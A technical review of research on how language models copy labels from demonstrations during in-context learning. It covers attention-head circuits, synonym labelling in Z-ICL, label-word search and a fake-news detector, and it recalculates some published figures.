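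Suppose two of four label words match, L is 2, and r is 1. If S is 4, m is 14.8 / 72.4, or about 0.20, and most of the attention goes to the sink. If S falls to 1, m rises to 14.8 / 20.5, or about 0.72. The formula fitted most readers well on prompts with twelve demonstrations. It also predicted their behaviour when each class had only one demonstration, but with eighteen demonstrations it overestimated the attention to matching labels.

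S falls in response to a signal that some label has already appeared twice. Heads in the early layers detect the repeat, and later heads carry the signal to the last arrow. Both labels repeat in the example, so the gate opens. Qwen3-4B retrieved the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class and 96% of the time with six. When no label repeated, it gave one of the prompt's labels in 10% of cases, while Llama-3.2-3B, whose gate is weaker, did so in 67%.

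A gate makes sense because most text contains no demonstrations, so copying a word after every arrow would usually be a mistake. The researchers tested this idea by training tiny models from scratch. A gate appeared only when copying didn't help on training prompts without repeated labels.

The reader heads favor recent labels. About two dozen other heads, called the brakes, cancel this bias by lowering the score of the label that came last. Without the brakes, the margin nearly triples, but the model tends to prefer the last label.

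The next table lists the main interventions in Qwen3-4B. The prompts differ from row to row, so each effect is comparable only with its own control.

| Intervention | Change in margin (nats) | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one demonstration's sentence with one of the other class | −2.87 | +0.08 with a different sentence of the same class |
| Patch the two heads that compute the test sentence's class, from a prompt whose test sentence belongs to the other class | −0.53 | Less than 0.05 in size for random pairs of heads |
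| Remove 20 readers | −0.74 | +0.02 for 20 random heads |
| Add the gate signal at twice its natural strength when no label repeats | +0.78 | −0.34 for a random signal |
| Remove 24 brakes | +1.39 | +0.22 for 24 random heads |

The researchers chose the readers and brakes on one set of prompts and measured their effects on another, which makes a chance result unlikely. The evidence for the gate is less certain. Adding the signal at its natural strength raised Qwen3-4B's margin by only 0.25 nats, with an interval that included zero, although the effect was clear in the 0.6, 1.7 and 8-billion-parameter models of the same family.

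No single reader was necessary, and removing the most important one reduced the margin by only 0.09 nats. Part of the reason is that no head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. The limited strength of each head doesn't fully explain the result, because the margin recovered only partly when the researchers removed seventeen of the twenty main readers and amplified the other three.

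When the labels are ordinary words, many more heads are involved, and the word-meaning prior also contributes to the answer from outside the circuit. This prior depends heavily on the MLPs. Removing most of them caused a drop of 3.8 nats with natural labels, compared with 1.1 with "foo" and "bar". Some heads also suppress the prior, and their combined effect rises from 1.7 nats in the smallest Qwen3 model to 4.0 in the 8-billion-parameter one. This helps explain why larger models follow flipped labels more readily.

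These results cover short sentences, one-word labels and at most twelve demonstrations, mostly with two classes. The same heads still accounted for most of the demonstrations' influence in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, where keeping only the circuit preserved 79% of that influence.

### Copying as a way of applying a judgement

In this circuit, the model both classifies the text and copies a label. It has to classify the sentence about carrots as being about food, and it must already have classified the soup and bread examples the same way. It can then give the right answer, "foo", only by copying the label from those examples.

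An error can arise in either part. The match fails if the model doesn't represent the distinction that the labels depend on. Gao and Gao found that their models never learned to label words by third letter, or by whether the number of letters was odd or even, however many demonstrations they saw. The models did not represent these properties in a form that the readers could use. When the researchers wrote the missing information into the activations by hand, accuracy on such prompts rose from 50% to 71%, so the rest of the circuit could already use it.

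The other kind of error comes from the stored label. If the demonstration about soup has the wrong label, every head can work exactly as it does on a correctly labeled prompt and the answer will still be wrong. Flipped labels cause this kind of error, which is why false induction heads look harmful only when the labels are false.

The circuit doesn't yet explain the copy effect itself, in which one very similar demonstration outweighs the rest. In the experiments with "foo" and "bar", the class of a demonstration's sentence affected the answer, but replacing the sentence with another of the same class made almost no difference. If this held generally, a near-copy of the test input would count no more than any other demonstration of its class. However, the experiments didn't include near-copies, and a model needs very little information to tell two classes apart. The heads in the three-step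 account compare fuller representations of the texts, so they could give a near-copy more weight. Patching the keys and values of a single near-identical demonstration would show whether they do.

### Liu's evidence that the model overrides a correct answer

Liu studied the internals of small models on the unanimous prompts, where every demonstration is labelled "cat" and the test input describes a dog. For each of these prompts, Liu ran a balanced prompt with the same test input and patched the output of its attention layers at the last token into the unanimous run. In Pythia-1B, patching three of the sixteen layers raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the balanced prompt's 0.443. Liu reports this as a 98.4% recovery. A typical set of three layers recovered only 18%, and patching the MLPs had little effect. Patching four of the 128 heads recovered 87.6%.

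By contrast, when Liu switched off the heads that contributed most directly to the answer "cat", the probability of "dog" stayed near zero. Accuracy with balanced labels also got worse. Liu concludes that these heads promote labels in general and that other heads take over when these are switched off.

This result may be partly due to the measure used. Pythia-1B gives "dog" almost no probability even without demonstrations, so weakening the model's tendency to predict "cat" would not by itself make "dog" probable. The margin between the two words would have been more informative.

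Liu also used the logit lens to track the answer across the layers of Llama-3.2-1B. In layers 9 to 11, "dog" scored above "cat" for nearly every description of a dog, even when every label was "cat". By layer 14, accuracy had fallen to 0%. Liu describes the model as encoding the correct answer and then overriding it.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. First, accuracy also fell with balanced labels, from about 100% to 49%, so the later layers lose many correct answers even when the labels are right. Second, the test inputs all described dogs, so the middle layers would also score 100% if they simply favoured "dog" over "cat" for any input. Liu argues that comparing the two kinds of prompt removes any such bias. The comparison supports the claim that the prompts diverge in the later layers, but descriptions of cats are needed to test whether the middle layers identify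 the correct answer.

Other work makes the claim plausible. Cho and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal states of Llama 3 70B after only 34 of the model's 80 layers. The classifier was right 84% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 66% of the time. The information was therefore already present at that layer, although the classifier needed labelled examples to extract it.

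Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, offer the best evidence on what happens between the middle and the end of the network. They took two prompts for the same task, one with the labels "true" and "false" and the other with these replaced by "cat" and "dog" respectively. The prompts had different test inputs, so the answer to the first was "true" and the answer to the second was "dog". They then replaced the internal state at the second prompt's last token with the one from the first prompt. In Gemma-7B, this changed little in an early layer. In layers 18 to 20, the answer usually became "cat", the first prompt's answer expressed in the second prompt's labels. In later layers, it became "true".

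The model therefore seems to compute an answer that doesn't depend on the label words, and only later converts it into one of the prompt's labels. Tao and colleagues found the same pattern in models with up to 70 billion parameters.

### Comparing the override with the key-value account

These results suggest a simpler explanation of the unanimous prompts, one that needs no separate override. The middle layers identify a dog. The later layers then attend to the label words to retrieve the label for dogs, but every label word holds "cat" as its value, so they can copy only "cat". Patching in attention outputs from a balanced prompt restores "dog" because that prompt has a "dog" label to copy.

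Both accounts find that the copy effect works through attention, is spread over many heads, and changes little when a few of them are removed. But they explain wrong answers differently. Liu treats the override as a distinct stage that the work on label anchors didn't predict, while Gao and Gao attribute both correct and incorrect answers to the same lookup. The drop in accuracy with balanced labels fits Gao and Gao's account better, because a special response to unanimous labels would not cause it.

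Liu's argument against Bayesian theories, that no Bayesian calculation would find the correct answer and then discard it, also looks weaker in this light. A Bayesian learner has to work out what the text describes before it can apply any rule, including "always write cat", so its intermediate state could be correct even when its output is not.

The two studies used different prompts and models, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Liu's work on the internals used models with 1 billion parameters, which may lack part of the circuit. Gao and Gao examined versions of OLMo-2 saved during training and found that the models could copy a repeated label from the start, but that matching by class came last. The 7-billion-parameter model had learned to do this by 630 billion tokens of training text, but the 1-billion-parameter model never did. A model that copies without matching would also do badly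 on balanced prompts, as Liu's smallest models did.

The key-value account may also explain the results of the test with "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb". Liu argues that false induction heads can't explain them, since there is no single wrong label to copy, but heads that read label words indiscriminately would spread probability over all five words, as the models did. Three of the five words also appeared twice in each prompt, which should be enough to open the gate. If so, eight different nonsense words should get much less probability, at least in Qwen models.

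### Training a model not to copy

All these experiments intervene in trained models. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* instead changes the training, with a method called HAPAX. A language model normally learns to predict every token in its training text. With HAPAX, it does not learn from tokens that a literal induction head could predict, which are those that complete a pair of tokens found earlier in the context. These made up 31.7% of the training text. The researchers trained two models with 1 billion parameters each, one with HAPAX and one in the ordinary way.

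The HAPAX model was much worse at literal copying. Its accuracy at repeating a random sequence of tokens was 66% below the ordinary model's. Only one of its 128 heads ever became a strong induction head by the usual measure, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect on copying, so the drop depended on which tokens were ignored.

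In-context learning was affected much less. The researchers tested 34 tasks in which the model has to produce something new, such as a country's capital or the plural of a noun. With five demonstrations, average accuracy was 19.5% for HAPAX and 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the demonstrations never contained the right answer, HAPAX scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. These scores are low, as expected from small models with little training, but they are evidence against the idea that all in-context learning develops from literal copying.

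Classifying text was the exception. The table gives accuracy on three of the tasks, in per cent.

| Task | Ordinary model | HAPAX | Ordinary model, right answer not shown | HAPAX, right answer not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 64.6 | 17.4 | 2.7 | 36.8 |
| News topic | 32.7 | 5.6 | 0.3 | 7.4 |
| Capital of a country | 29.6 | 42.3 | 30.7 | 42.3 |

With two sentiment labels, leaving out the right one means that all five demonstrations have the wrong one. The ordinary model was then right only 2.7% of the time, which confirms, in a separately trained model, Liu's result for unanimous labels. HAPAX gave the wrong label far less often. But when the demonstrations included the right label, it scored only 17.4%. Guessing between the two labels would give 50%, so it was probably answering with other words.

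The drop may exaggerate how much classification depends on copying, because HAPAX seems to discourage copying as well as withhold practice at it. The model learns only from next tokens that have not yet followed the current token in that context, so training rewards it for avoiding repetition. Of the ten heads that most resembled induction heads, six lowered the probability of the token they would normally copy. When every label in a prompt follows the same punctuation mark, this tendency makes the model less likely to give a label the prompt has already used. HAPAX training made the model better at the rare prompts that omit the right label, but much worse at ordinary prompts, which include it.

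## Synonyms and other replacements for the label words

Z-ICL, a method by Lyu and colleagues, classifies texts without any labelled examples. Its prompts contain pseudo-demonstrations, which pair unlabelled sentences with random labels. The method relies on Min and colleagues' finding that demonstrations help mainly by showing the kind of text, the set of labels and the format, all of which randomly labelled sentences can show. Sentences similar to the test input should show the kind of text best, but a model is also most likely to copy their labels, which here are random. Lyu and colleagues therefore avoided the most similar sentences and used synonyms of the possible answers as labels.

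### How Z-ICL works

Suppose the test input is a review of headphones and the possible answers are "great" and "terrible". Z-ICL has three steps.

1. **Find sentences.** The program searches a large collection of ordinary text for the 16 sentences closest in meaning to the review. It then takes the sentence next to each of these in the collection, which Lyu and colleagues call the physical neighbour. If the search finds "The left earpiece died after three weeks", the physical neighbour might be "I wear them on the train to work".
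2. **Attach labels.** For each physical neighbour, the program picks one of the possible answers at random and attaches a synonym of it. It writes "good" if it picked "great" and "bad" if it picked "terrible".
3. **Choose an answer.** The model reads the 16 pseudo-demonstrations and the review, and the program compares the probabilities of the original words, "great" and "terrible".

With direct scoring, the answer is

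ŷ = argmax over y in Y of P(y | x₁, ỹ₁, …, x₁₆, ỹ₁₆, x).

Here x is the test input, xᵢ is a physical neighbour and ỹᵢ is the synonym attached to it. Y is the set of original answers, and "argmax" means the member of Y with the highest probability. The synonyms are not in Y, so repeating one can't count as an answer. With channel scoring, the answer is instead

ŷ = argmax over y in Y of P(x | ỹ₁, x₁, …, ỹ₁₆, x₁₆, y).

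The researchers chose the synonyms by hand. For five-level ratings, they replaced "terrible", "bad", "okay", "good" and "great" with "horrible", "negative", "neutral", "positive" and "excellent". The text collection covered 16 kinds of English writing, including news, court opinions, tweets and product reviews.

### Original labels, random words and synonyms

Lyu and colleagues tested the choice of label words separately, using GPT-J with channel scoring on six datasets. They compared the original answer words, synonyms, and random English words, with one fixed random word assigned to each class. They paired each kind of label with three sets of sentences: the 16 nearest, 16 drawn at random from the 4,096 nearest, and the physical neighbours.

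Synonyms did best with all three sets of sentences, followed by random words and then the original words. The gap between synonyms and the original words was largest with the nearest sentences and smallest with physical neighbours. This is consistent with synonyms reducing copying, because there is less copying to reduce with physical neighbours.

A random word carries no information about sentiment, so random words can only have done better than "great" and "terrible" because the original words were hurting performance. Synonyms did better still, which suggests that a label's meaning helps the model work out the task. The examples also needed some kind of label, as prompts with only the retrieved sentences did significantly worse. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) likewise found that unlabelled examples were worse than no examples for detecting illicit online promotion.

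However, this comparison used channel scoring, in which the model never produces a label word, so it doesn't directly test whether synonyms stop a model from repeating one.

The researchers also looked for copying inside the model, using the approach of Halawi's group to find the attention heads most responsible for it and then switching those heads off. Performance improved for every set of sentences, most for the nearest sentences and least for physical neighbours. It improved much less when the labels were synonyms, which suggests there was less copying left to remove.

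This evidence is indirect. A prompt that already works well has less room to improve for any reason, and the paper reports no comparison with switching off random heads. Halawi's group also looked for heads that raise the probability of the label words they attend to. If a model passes on the meaning of a synonym through other heads, switching off the selected heads would have little effect, and the experiment would miss that copying. A more direct test, which Lyu and colleagues didn't run, would repeat the experiment in which the test review appears among the demonstrations, but label the duplicate "good" or "bad" and measure how far the margin between "great" and "terrible" moves.

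### Results of the full method

The next table gives GPT-J's average accuracy. Six of the nine datasets contain reviews or tweets of a kind found in the text collection. The other three contain film reviews, which the collection did not cover.

| Demonstrations | Channel, six covered datasets | Channel, three film datasets | Direct, six covered datasets | Direct, three film datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
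| None | 61.0 | 51.3 | 54.8 | 43.8 |
| Random sentences, random original labels | 60.7 | 62.9 | 59.4 | 56.1 |
| Nearest sentences, random original labels | 58.5 | 56.3 | 59.9 | 53.9 |
| Z-ICL | 65.8 | 67.7 | 61.6 | 64.8 |
| Training examples, random labels | 67.4 | 71.5 | 63.2 | 68.6 |
| Training examples, correct labels | 67.9 | 72.6 | 65.4 | 72.7 |

With channel scoring on the covered datasets, using the nearest sentences with random original labels as demonstrations scored lower than using no demonstrations. The two precautions together raised the score from 58.5 to 65.8, about two points below the score with correctly labelled training examples. The gap was wider for film reviews, but it narrowed when the researchers added unlabelled film reviews that made the collection only 2% larger.

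Z-ICL beats having no demonstrations in 42 of the 46 comparisons in Lyu and colleagues' tables, although they report that it does so consistently, on all datasets and models. Three of the four exceptions involve tweets, which the models had to classify as negative, neutral or positive. With direct scoring, GPT-J's accuracy fell from 39.5% without demonstrations to 20.5% with Z-ICL, well below the 33% expected from guessing. The standard deviation over five runs was 0.1, so this was not due to an unlucky draw of labels. GPT-3 fell from 37.8% to 28.3% in the same test. Demonstrations in general seem to have hurt on this task, since GPT-J scored only 35.0% even with correctly labelled examples.

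The problem also affects text other than tweets. The next table groups the datasets by number of classes and shows the average number of points the two precautions added over using the nearest sentences and the original labels.

| Model | Channel, two classes | Channel, three or five classes | Direct, two classes | Direct, three or five classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | +12.0 | +4.5 | +11.3 | −3.3 |
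| GPT-NeoX | +10.2 | +4.3 | +10.2 | −1.6 |

With direct scoring, the precautions helped on every two-class dataset but helped neither model on any of the four datasets with more classes. The detailed comparison of label words can't explain this, because it used only channel scoring.

The choice of synonyms is one plausible cause. With two classes, any favourable word can only stand for the one favourable answer. With five classes, the demonstrations replace "good" with "positive" and "great" with "excellent", but "positive" is about as close in meaning to "great" as to "good". A model could therefore recognise the task and still match a synonym to the wrong answer. The tweet labels had a similar problem, since "normal" is an odd substitute for "neutral".

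### Whether copying needs the same word

Replacing the label words in the demonstrations with synonyms should remove the harm from copying while keeping the useful information. If a model copies a label by repeating the word, it can't copy an answer that doesn't appear in the demonstrations. The model should still be able to infer the task, because a synonym means nearly the same thing as the original label.

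Two studies give some support to the first step. Liu's base models gave much of their probability to words from the label slots and little to words that had not appeared there. In Gao and Gao's circuit, the model stores the identity of the label word, and the reader heads then copy it. Three of the 72 groups of keys and values they examined in Qwen3-4B's upper layers accounted for about half of the effect of exchanging two labels. A model that works this way would copy "good" from a demonstration labelled "good".

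Models can also copy meanings. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied four open models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters and found two kinds of copying heads. Token induction heads copy the exact next token, while concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word, which the model can then express differently, for example in another language.

To separate the concept heads from the token heads, the researchers gave the models a list of ten words followed by a matching list of translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. In Llama-2-7B, disabling the concept heads lowered accuracy on translations, synonyms and antonyms but not on exact copying. Disabling the token heads ruined the copying of nonsense but mostly did not affect the other tasks. With 32 token heads disabled, the model paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat, changing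 "in many cases" to "many times".

A neighbour labelled "good" could therefore still make "great" more probable. Suppose that copying from this neighbour raises the log-probability of "good" by 2.0 nats, of "great" by 0.8 and of "terrible" by 0.3. (These numbers are invented.) The margin between the two permitted answers moves by

0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 nats,

compared with perhaps 2.0 nats if the neighbour's label had been "great" itself. The synonym has removed three quarters of the copying and left the rest. With an unrelated label such as "table", "great" and "terrible" would rise about equally and the margin would hardly move.

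It is unknown how much polarity a synonym passes on in a classification prompt. Feucht and colleagues did not test classification, and their two kinds of heads were less distinct for single-token words, which most label words are. A prompt with "good" or "bad" in every label slot also makes the model more likely to repeat those exact words, so the concept heads may contribute less than they do in a list of translations.

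A synonym such as "good" can help the model recognise a sentiment task only because it is related to "great" and opposed to "terrible", and the same relation also lets a neighbour's label influence the answer. A more distant word would pass on less of the label but also give the model less information about the task. In the comparison with random words, the gain in task information evidently outweighed whatever copying the synonyms allowed. This may depend on the labels being random, because "good" and "bad" then appear about equally often over 16 demonstrations, and much of their influence cancels out unless one sentence is much closer to the test input than the others.

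### Why the answer has to come from a fixed list

Synonym labelling works only if the program chooses among the original label words. The invented probabilities below show why, using one test review with its closest demonstration labelled first "good" and then "bad".

| Label of the closest demonstration | "good" | "bad" | "great" | "terrible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.030 | 0.010 |
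| "bad" | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.024 | 0.012 |

When the model must choose between "great" and "terrible", it chooses "great" in both cases, by 3 to 1 in the first and 2 to 1 in the second. The change in the neighbour's label reduces the margin from 1.1 to 0.7 nats but doesn't change the answer. If the model can instead write any word and writes the most probable one, it would answer "good" in the first case and "bad" in the second, neither of which is a permitted answer. An evaluator could count "good" as "great" and "bad" as "terrible", but then the result would change with the neighbour's label, which is the copy effect again.

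This makes the method hard to use with a chat service that returns only text. The user could ask for "great" or "terrible" in the instructions, but the demonstrations would contradict this, and some models might follow the demonstrations. Even when the choice is restricted to the allowed answers, it depends on 4% or less of the model's probability in this example. This is more of a risk when several answers have similar meanings, as in the five-level ratings.

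### When the labels are correct

Z-ICL picks each neighbour's label at random, so the label carries no information about the test input and blocking copying removes only noise. In most other uses of in-context learning, a person has labelled the examples, and the label of a similar text is one of the most useful things in the prompt.

In the codebook experiments of Mishra and colleagues, adding the 20 most similar labelled reports of political violence raised Mistral-7B's F1 score from 0.548 to 0.774, and the reports' labels alone were enough to produce most of that gain. Random examples lowered the score in all 12 combinations of model, dataset and test split, so the benefit depended on similarity. If synonyms had stopped the model from using the labels of similar reports, much of the gain from adding those reports could have disappeared.

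The loss might be smaller than that. A synonym that keeps some of the original label's meaning would also keep some of the useful signal, and a strong model might work out that "good" in the demonstrations corresponds to "great" in the answers. Comparing original labels with synonyms on correctly labelled nearest neighbours would settle the question, but Lyu and colleagues used synonyms only with random labels.

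Labels can also be unreliable without being random. In *Self-ICL* (2023), the model writes its own example questions from the test question and uses its answers to them as the labels. The paper treats the copying effect as a danger, because the invented questions may closely resemble the test question and the answers may be wrong. It therefore asks the model for "new", "diverse" and "creative" questions but keeps the original labels. Without those words in the instruction, the questions were more similar to the test question and accuracy was lower.

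Replacing the model's own answers with random labels also lowered accuracy, though it stayed higher than with no demonstrations. The model's guesses therefore seem to have carried useful information, which a method that blocked all copying would discard. According to the paper, the drop could also come from models following whatever rule the labels suggest, not only from copying the most similar example.

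### Searching for good label words

Synonym labelling uses one set of words in the demonstrations and another for the answers. Most researchers who study label words use the same set for both and look for the words that work best. In *On the relationship between the choice of representation and in-context learning*, Marinescu, Cho and Oermann (2025) had a program search the model's vocabulary for the best label words.

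The search needs K texts whose classes are known. Let f(x, l) be the model's raw score for the word l after the text x. For each class c, the program looks for a word l_c that maximises

Σₖ [ f(xₖ, correct word) − log Σ_c exp f(xₖ, l_c) ].

The expression in brackets is the log-probability of the correct word when the model can choose only among the label words. The program starts with random words. It tries every candidate for one class with the other words fixed and keeps any improvement. It repeats this for each class in turn until nothing improves. The researchers ran it from ten random starts and kept the best result.

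They varied K, the number of texts, from 10 to 100 to get label sets of different quality. For three emotions, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct found "biomedical", "malware" and "cloudy" with 10 texts, "panic", "rage" and "Cheers" with 40, and "fear", "angry" and "happy" with 70. One of the labels from the smallest model, which has 1 billion parameters, was a Nepali word for danger. The researchers then used each set to label up to 40 correct, randomly chosen demonstrations.

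Accuracy without demonstrations ranged from 33 to 87% across the label sets for three emotions and from 20 to 76% for five. Demonstrations usually improved accuracy but seldom changed which sets were best. The rank correlation between accuracy with and without demonstrations was at least 0.76 for the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models and between 0.38 and 0.78 for the smallest model. For the larger models, testing candidate words without demonstrations would therefore have been a good guide to which words worked best with them. These results come from a single synthetic dataset of 1,000 sentences, with at most ten label sets per model.

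Marinescu and colleagues use the result to reinterpret Pan and colleagues' finding that abstract labels can give lower accuracy than randomly assigned natural ones. They argue that accuracy with abstract labels starts much lower, and that a small model may learn from the demonstrations but still not reach the accuracy it gets with randomly assigned natural labels.

They also make a stronger claim, that the choice of words and learning from demonstrations are largely independent. They write the model's prediction as a product,

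P(label | text, demonstrations) ∝ q(label | text, demonstrations) × P(label | text),

and assume that q, the part due to learning, is about the same for any label words. Their own results don't fit this well. Suppose the demonstrations add 2 nats in favour of the right answer in a two-class task. A pair of words that starts at even odds would go from 50% to 88%, and a pair that starts at 88% would go to 98%. If learning were independent of the words, the worst label sets should therefore gain the most. In the experiments, sets that started between 40 and 60% gained the most, 15 to 25 points, while many of the worst sets hardly improved. Poor label words seem to make the demonstrations harder to learn from, which agrees with Gao and Gao's finding that demonstrations had less influence with "foo" and "bar" than with meaningful words.

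Information about meaning can also come from outside the label word. Bodner had the decision model Jev choose among 24 invented tools with names such as "Mossgate Queue", in which only the second word indicates what the tool does. Accuracy was 5.8% with the first word alone, not much better than the 2.8% with meaningless codes, whereas the second word alone worked about as well as the full name. But once every option had a one-line description, codes did as well as names. This suggests that a prompt could also reduce copying by describing "great" and "terrible" in its instructions and using random words as the labels in the demonstrations. The model would learn the task from the descriptions, and the labels would have no polarity. Bodner's experiment concerned the names of the options, so it doesn't show whether this would work.

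### Several label words per example

A single word may describe a class poorly. In *Logit Separability-Driven Samples and Multiple Class-Related Words Selection*, Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2025) attached several words to each demonstration, a method they call LICL. One of their prompts labels a complaint "negative unhealthy unjust" and a favourable review "positive good favorable".

LICL begins with a pool of words related to each class and removes those that don't separate the classes in the model's scores. It then adds words to the demonstrations one at a time, choosing the word with the highest average score on held-out texts of the class, and stops when accuracy on those texts falls. It also selects demonstrations that the model already classifies clearly. All the labels are correct, and the held-out texts come from the full training set, so LICL needs a lot of labelled data, while Z-ICL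 needs none.

In Zhu and colleagues' tests on seven datasets with one demonstration per class, adding words to LICL's demonstrations raised average accuracy from 82.9 to 84.5% for Llama-2-7B and from 66.7 to 70.6% for the smaller GPT2-XL, with the class names as the possible answers. When the demonstrations were random, GPT2-XL gained about 7 points. The gain did not change consistently with more demonstrations. With five per class, the extra words added about 9 points for GPT2-XL on three of the datasets, compared with about 3 points with one per class. With eight per class, they added between 0.1 and 1.3 points for Llama-3-8B, compared with an average of about 2 points with one per class.

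The words have to suit the model. When Zhu and colleagues picked the same number of words at random from the filtered pool, Llama-2-7B did worse on six of the seven datasets than with a single label word. The best word isn't always a synonym. For a dataset of question types, they changed five class names, including "entity" to "animal" and "location" to "state". An animal is only one kind of entity, but accuracy rose from 70.4 to 78.4% for Llama-2-7B and from 54.2 to 70.0% for GPT2-XL. Lyu and colleagues relied on their own sense of which words mean the same when they chose synonyms, so their choices may not be the words that work best for a model.

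LICL was not designed to reduce copying, and Zhu and colleagues didn't measure copying. But in one test, they let the model answer with any of the words in the filtered pool, most of which the prompt had not used as labels. Llama-2-7B's average accuracy on five datasets fell from 81.1% to 76.7%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the extra words disrupt what the model has learned from the demonstrations, which would be a problem for any method that uses unseen words as answers.

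The same change also lowered accuracy without demonstrations, from 66.5% to 63.8% for Llama-2-7B. For GPT2-XL, the loss was larger without demonstrations (4.8 points) than with them (2.7 points). A long list of candidate words therefore seems to lower accuracy in itself. Z-ICL keeps its list of answers short, so this result is only weak evidence against it.

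## Two applied tests: fake news and illicit promotion

A false report about a new event is hard to detect automatically because the names and places involved may not appear in a classifier's training data, which covers earlier events, and nobody has labelled examples yet. In *Collaborative Evolution*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a detector for this situation, Multi-Round Collaboration Detection (MRCD). Like Z-ICL, it pairs retrieved texts with random synonyms of the answer words.

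### How the fake-news detector works

MRCD combines a small classifier with a larger language model. The classifier, usually RoBERTa, is trained on labelled posts about past events. The language model, such as Llama3-8B, learns only from its prompt. The first round has four steps.

1. **Find news.** The program searches Bing News and a stored collection of articles for the four texts that best match the wording of the new post.
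2. **Attach labels.** Each text gets a random label, such as "realistic" or "unrealistic".
3. **Add background.** The program looks up the main names in the post on Wikipedia and adds what it finds to the prompt.
4. **Compare answers.** Both models classify the post as real or fake. If they agree and the small model's confidence is at least 0.8, the post and its label go into a "clean" pool. Otherwise the post waits for the next round.

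In later rounds, the demonstrations come from the clean pool and carry the labels that the models agreed on. The small model also trains on this pool, and after three rounds it classifies the remaining cases. On Twitter16, which has 1,426 test posts, this procedure raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 0.644 to 0.772.

Zhou and colleagues argue that labelling the retrieved news "real" or "fake" can cause copy effects, in which the model copies the labels instead of judging whether the content is true. They expect synonyms for these labels to prevent this. Lyu and colleagues used synonyms and also avoided the most similar sentences, but MRCD retrieves the closest matches and relies on synonyms alone.

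The prompt makes this a weaker test of synonyms than it could be. Each retrieved article is followed by the question of whether the news is "more real or more fake", and then by the random label, so the words "real" and "fake" stay in the prompt whichever labels the researchers choose. The model also doesn't need the labels to work out the task. Helping it do so was the main advantage of synonyms over random words in Z-ICL.

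### The comparison of label words

In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues compare several pairs of labels. They don't name the model or dataset, but the results without demonstrations match those of Llama3-8B on Twitter16 elsewhere in the paper. The last column below gives F1 recalculated from the printed precision and recall, as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Demonstrations | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Printed F1 | Recalculated F1 |
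|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.562 | 0.574 | 0.531 | 0.552 | 0.552 |
| Retrieved news, no labels | 0.578 | 0.579 | 0.692 | 0.634 | 0.630 |
| Real/Fake | 0.589 | 0.564 | 0.795 | 0.642 | 0.660 |
| True/False | 0.598 | 0.595 | 0.710 | 0.647 | 0.647 |
| Reliable/Unreliable | 0.604 | 0.588 | 0.722 | 0.648 | 0.648 |
| Convincing/Incredible | 0.608 | 0.586 | 0.714 | 0.644 | 0.644 |
| Examples from the training data | 0.584 | 0.592 | 0.645 | 0.626 | 0.617 |
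| Two real and two fake test posts, correctly labelled | 0.622 | 0.607 | 0.717 | 0.658 | 0.657 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that synonyms do better because they avoid copy effects. The difference is small, however. Convincing/Incredible beats Real/Fake by 0.019, or about 27 of the 1,426 posts. If the two runs were independent, the standard error of that difference would be

√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 1426) ≈ 0.018,

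so the gap is about one standard error. Both runs used the same posts, and a paired comparison could be more sensitive. With only two possible answers, every changed answer turns a right one wrong or a wrong one right. A net gain of 27 would exceed two standard errors only if fewer than about 180 answers changed, and the paper doesn't report that number.

The ranking also depends on the measure. Real/Fake has the lowest printed F1 of the four label pairs, but its recalculated F1 of 0.660 is the highest in the table. Averaging several very uneven runs could produce this mismatch, but the paper mentions no repeated runs.

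The accuracy of True/False is doubtful too. Twitter16's test set has 719 real and 707 fake posts, so accuracy can be calculated from precision and recall if we know which class is positive. The paper doesn't specify this, but both choices give similar results. For True/False, the accuracy should be 0.610 or 0.617, not the reported 0.598. The same calculation gives 0.605 or 0.611 for Reliable/Unreliable, 0.601 or 0.608 for Convincing/Incredible, and 0.587 or 0.594 for Real/Fake. Whichever class is positive, True/False then comes first and Real/Fake still comes last.

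This does not necessarily count against synonyms. Zhou and colleagues group True/False with Real/Fake as labels that match the task's own answers, but the model has to answer "real" or "fake", so "true" and "false" are also synonyms. If we count them that way, the model classifies 13 to 27 more posts correctly with each of the three synonym pairs than with Real/Fake, according to the printed figures. However, all three comparisons use the same Real/Fake run, so an unlucky draw of labels in that run would affect them all.

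### Whether copying explains the difference

Zhou and colleagues did not measure how often the model repeated a label, which random labels would have made easy. If a model ignores the random labels, its answers will match the closest article's label about half the time. If it copies that label on a share c of the posts, they will match 0.5 + c/2 of the time.

The accuracies allow a rough guess at c. Suppose the model is right 60.8% of the time when it doesn't copy, as with the best synonyms, and 50% of the time when it copies a random label. Then

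0.608(1 − c) + 0.5c = 0.589,

which gives c ≈ 0.18. Copying on about one post in six could therefore explain the whole gap. The answers would then match the closest article's label about 59% of the time.

This explanation also fits poorly with the split between real and fake answers. Copying random labels should push the model toward an even split. But with Real/Fake as the labels, the model gave one answer to about 70% of the posts, judging by its precision and recall, compared with 59 to 62% for the other three pairs. A preference for one of the two words would explain this better than copying from neighbours. Similarly, some models in Guo and Yuan's experiments nearly always answered "circle".

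The comparison of synonyms omits realistic/unrealistic, the pair supposedly used in the main experiment. The results printed for the first round of that experiment are almost the same as those for Reliable/Unreliable, so one of the two descriptions may be wrong. "Incredible" is an odd substitute for "fake" because it can mean excellent as well as hard to believe. Yet the pair that includes it has the highest printed accuracy, which suggests that closeness of meaning mattered little in these prompts.

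The first-round accuracy the paper gives for Llama3-8B, 0.604, doesn't match a separate breakdown of the results. In that breakdown, Llama was right on 75.8% of the 637 posts in the clean pool and on 31.6% of the other 789, which gives an overall accuracy of 0.513. For RoBERTa, the same calculation gives 0.636, close to the reported 0.644.

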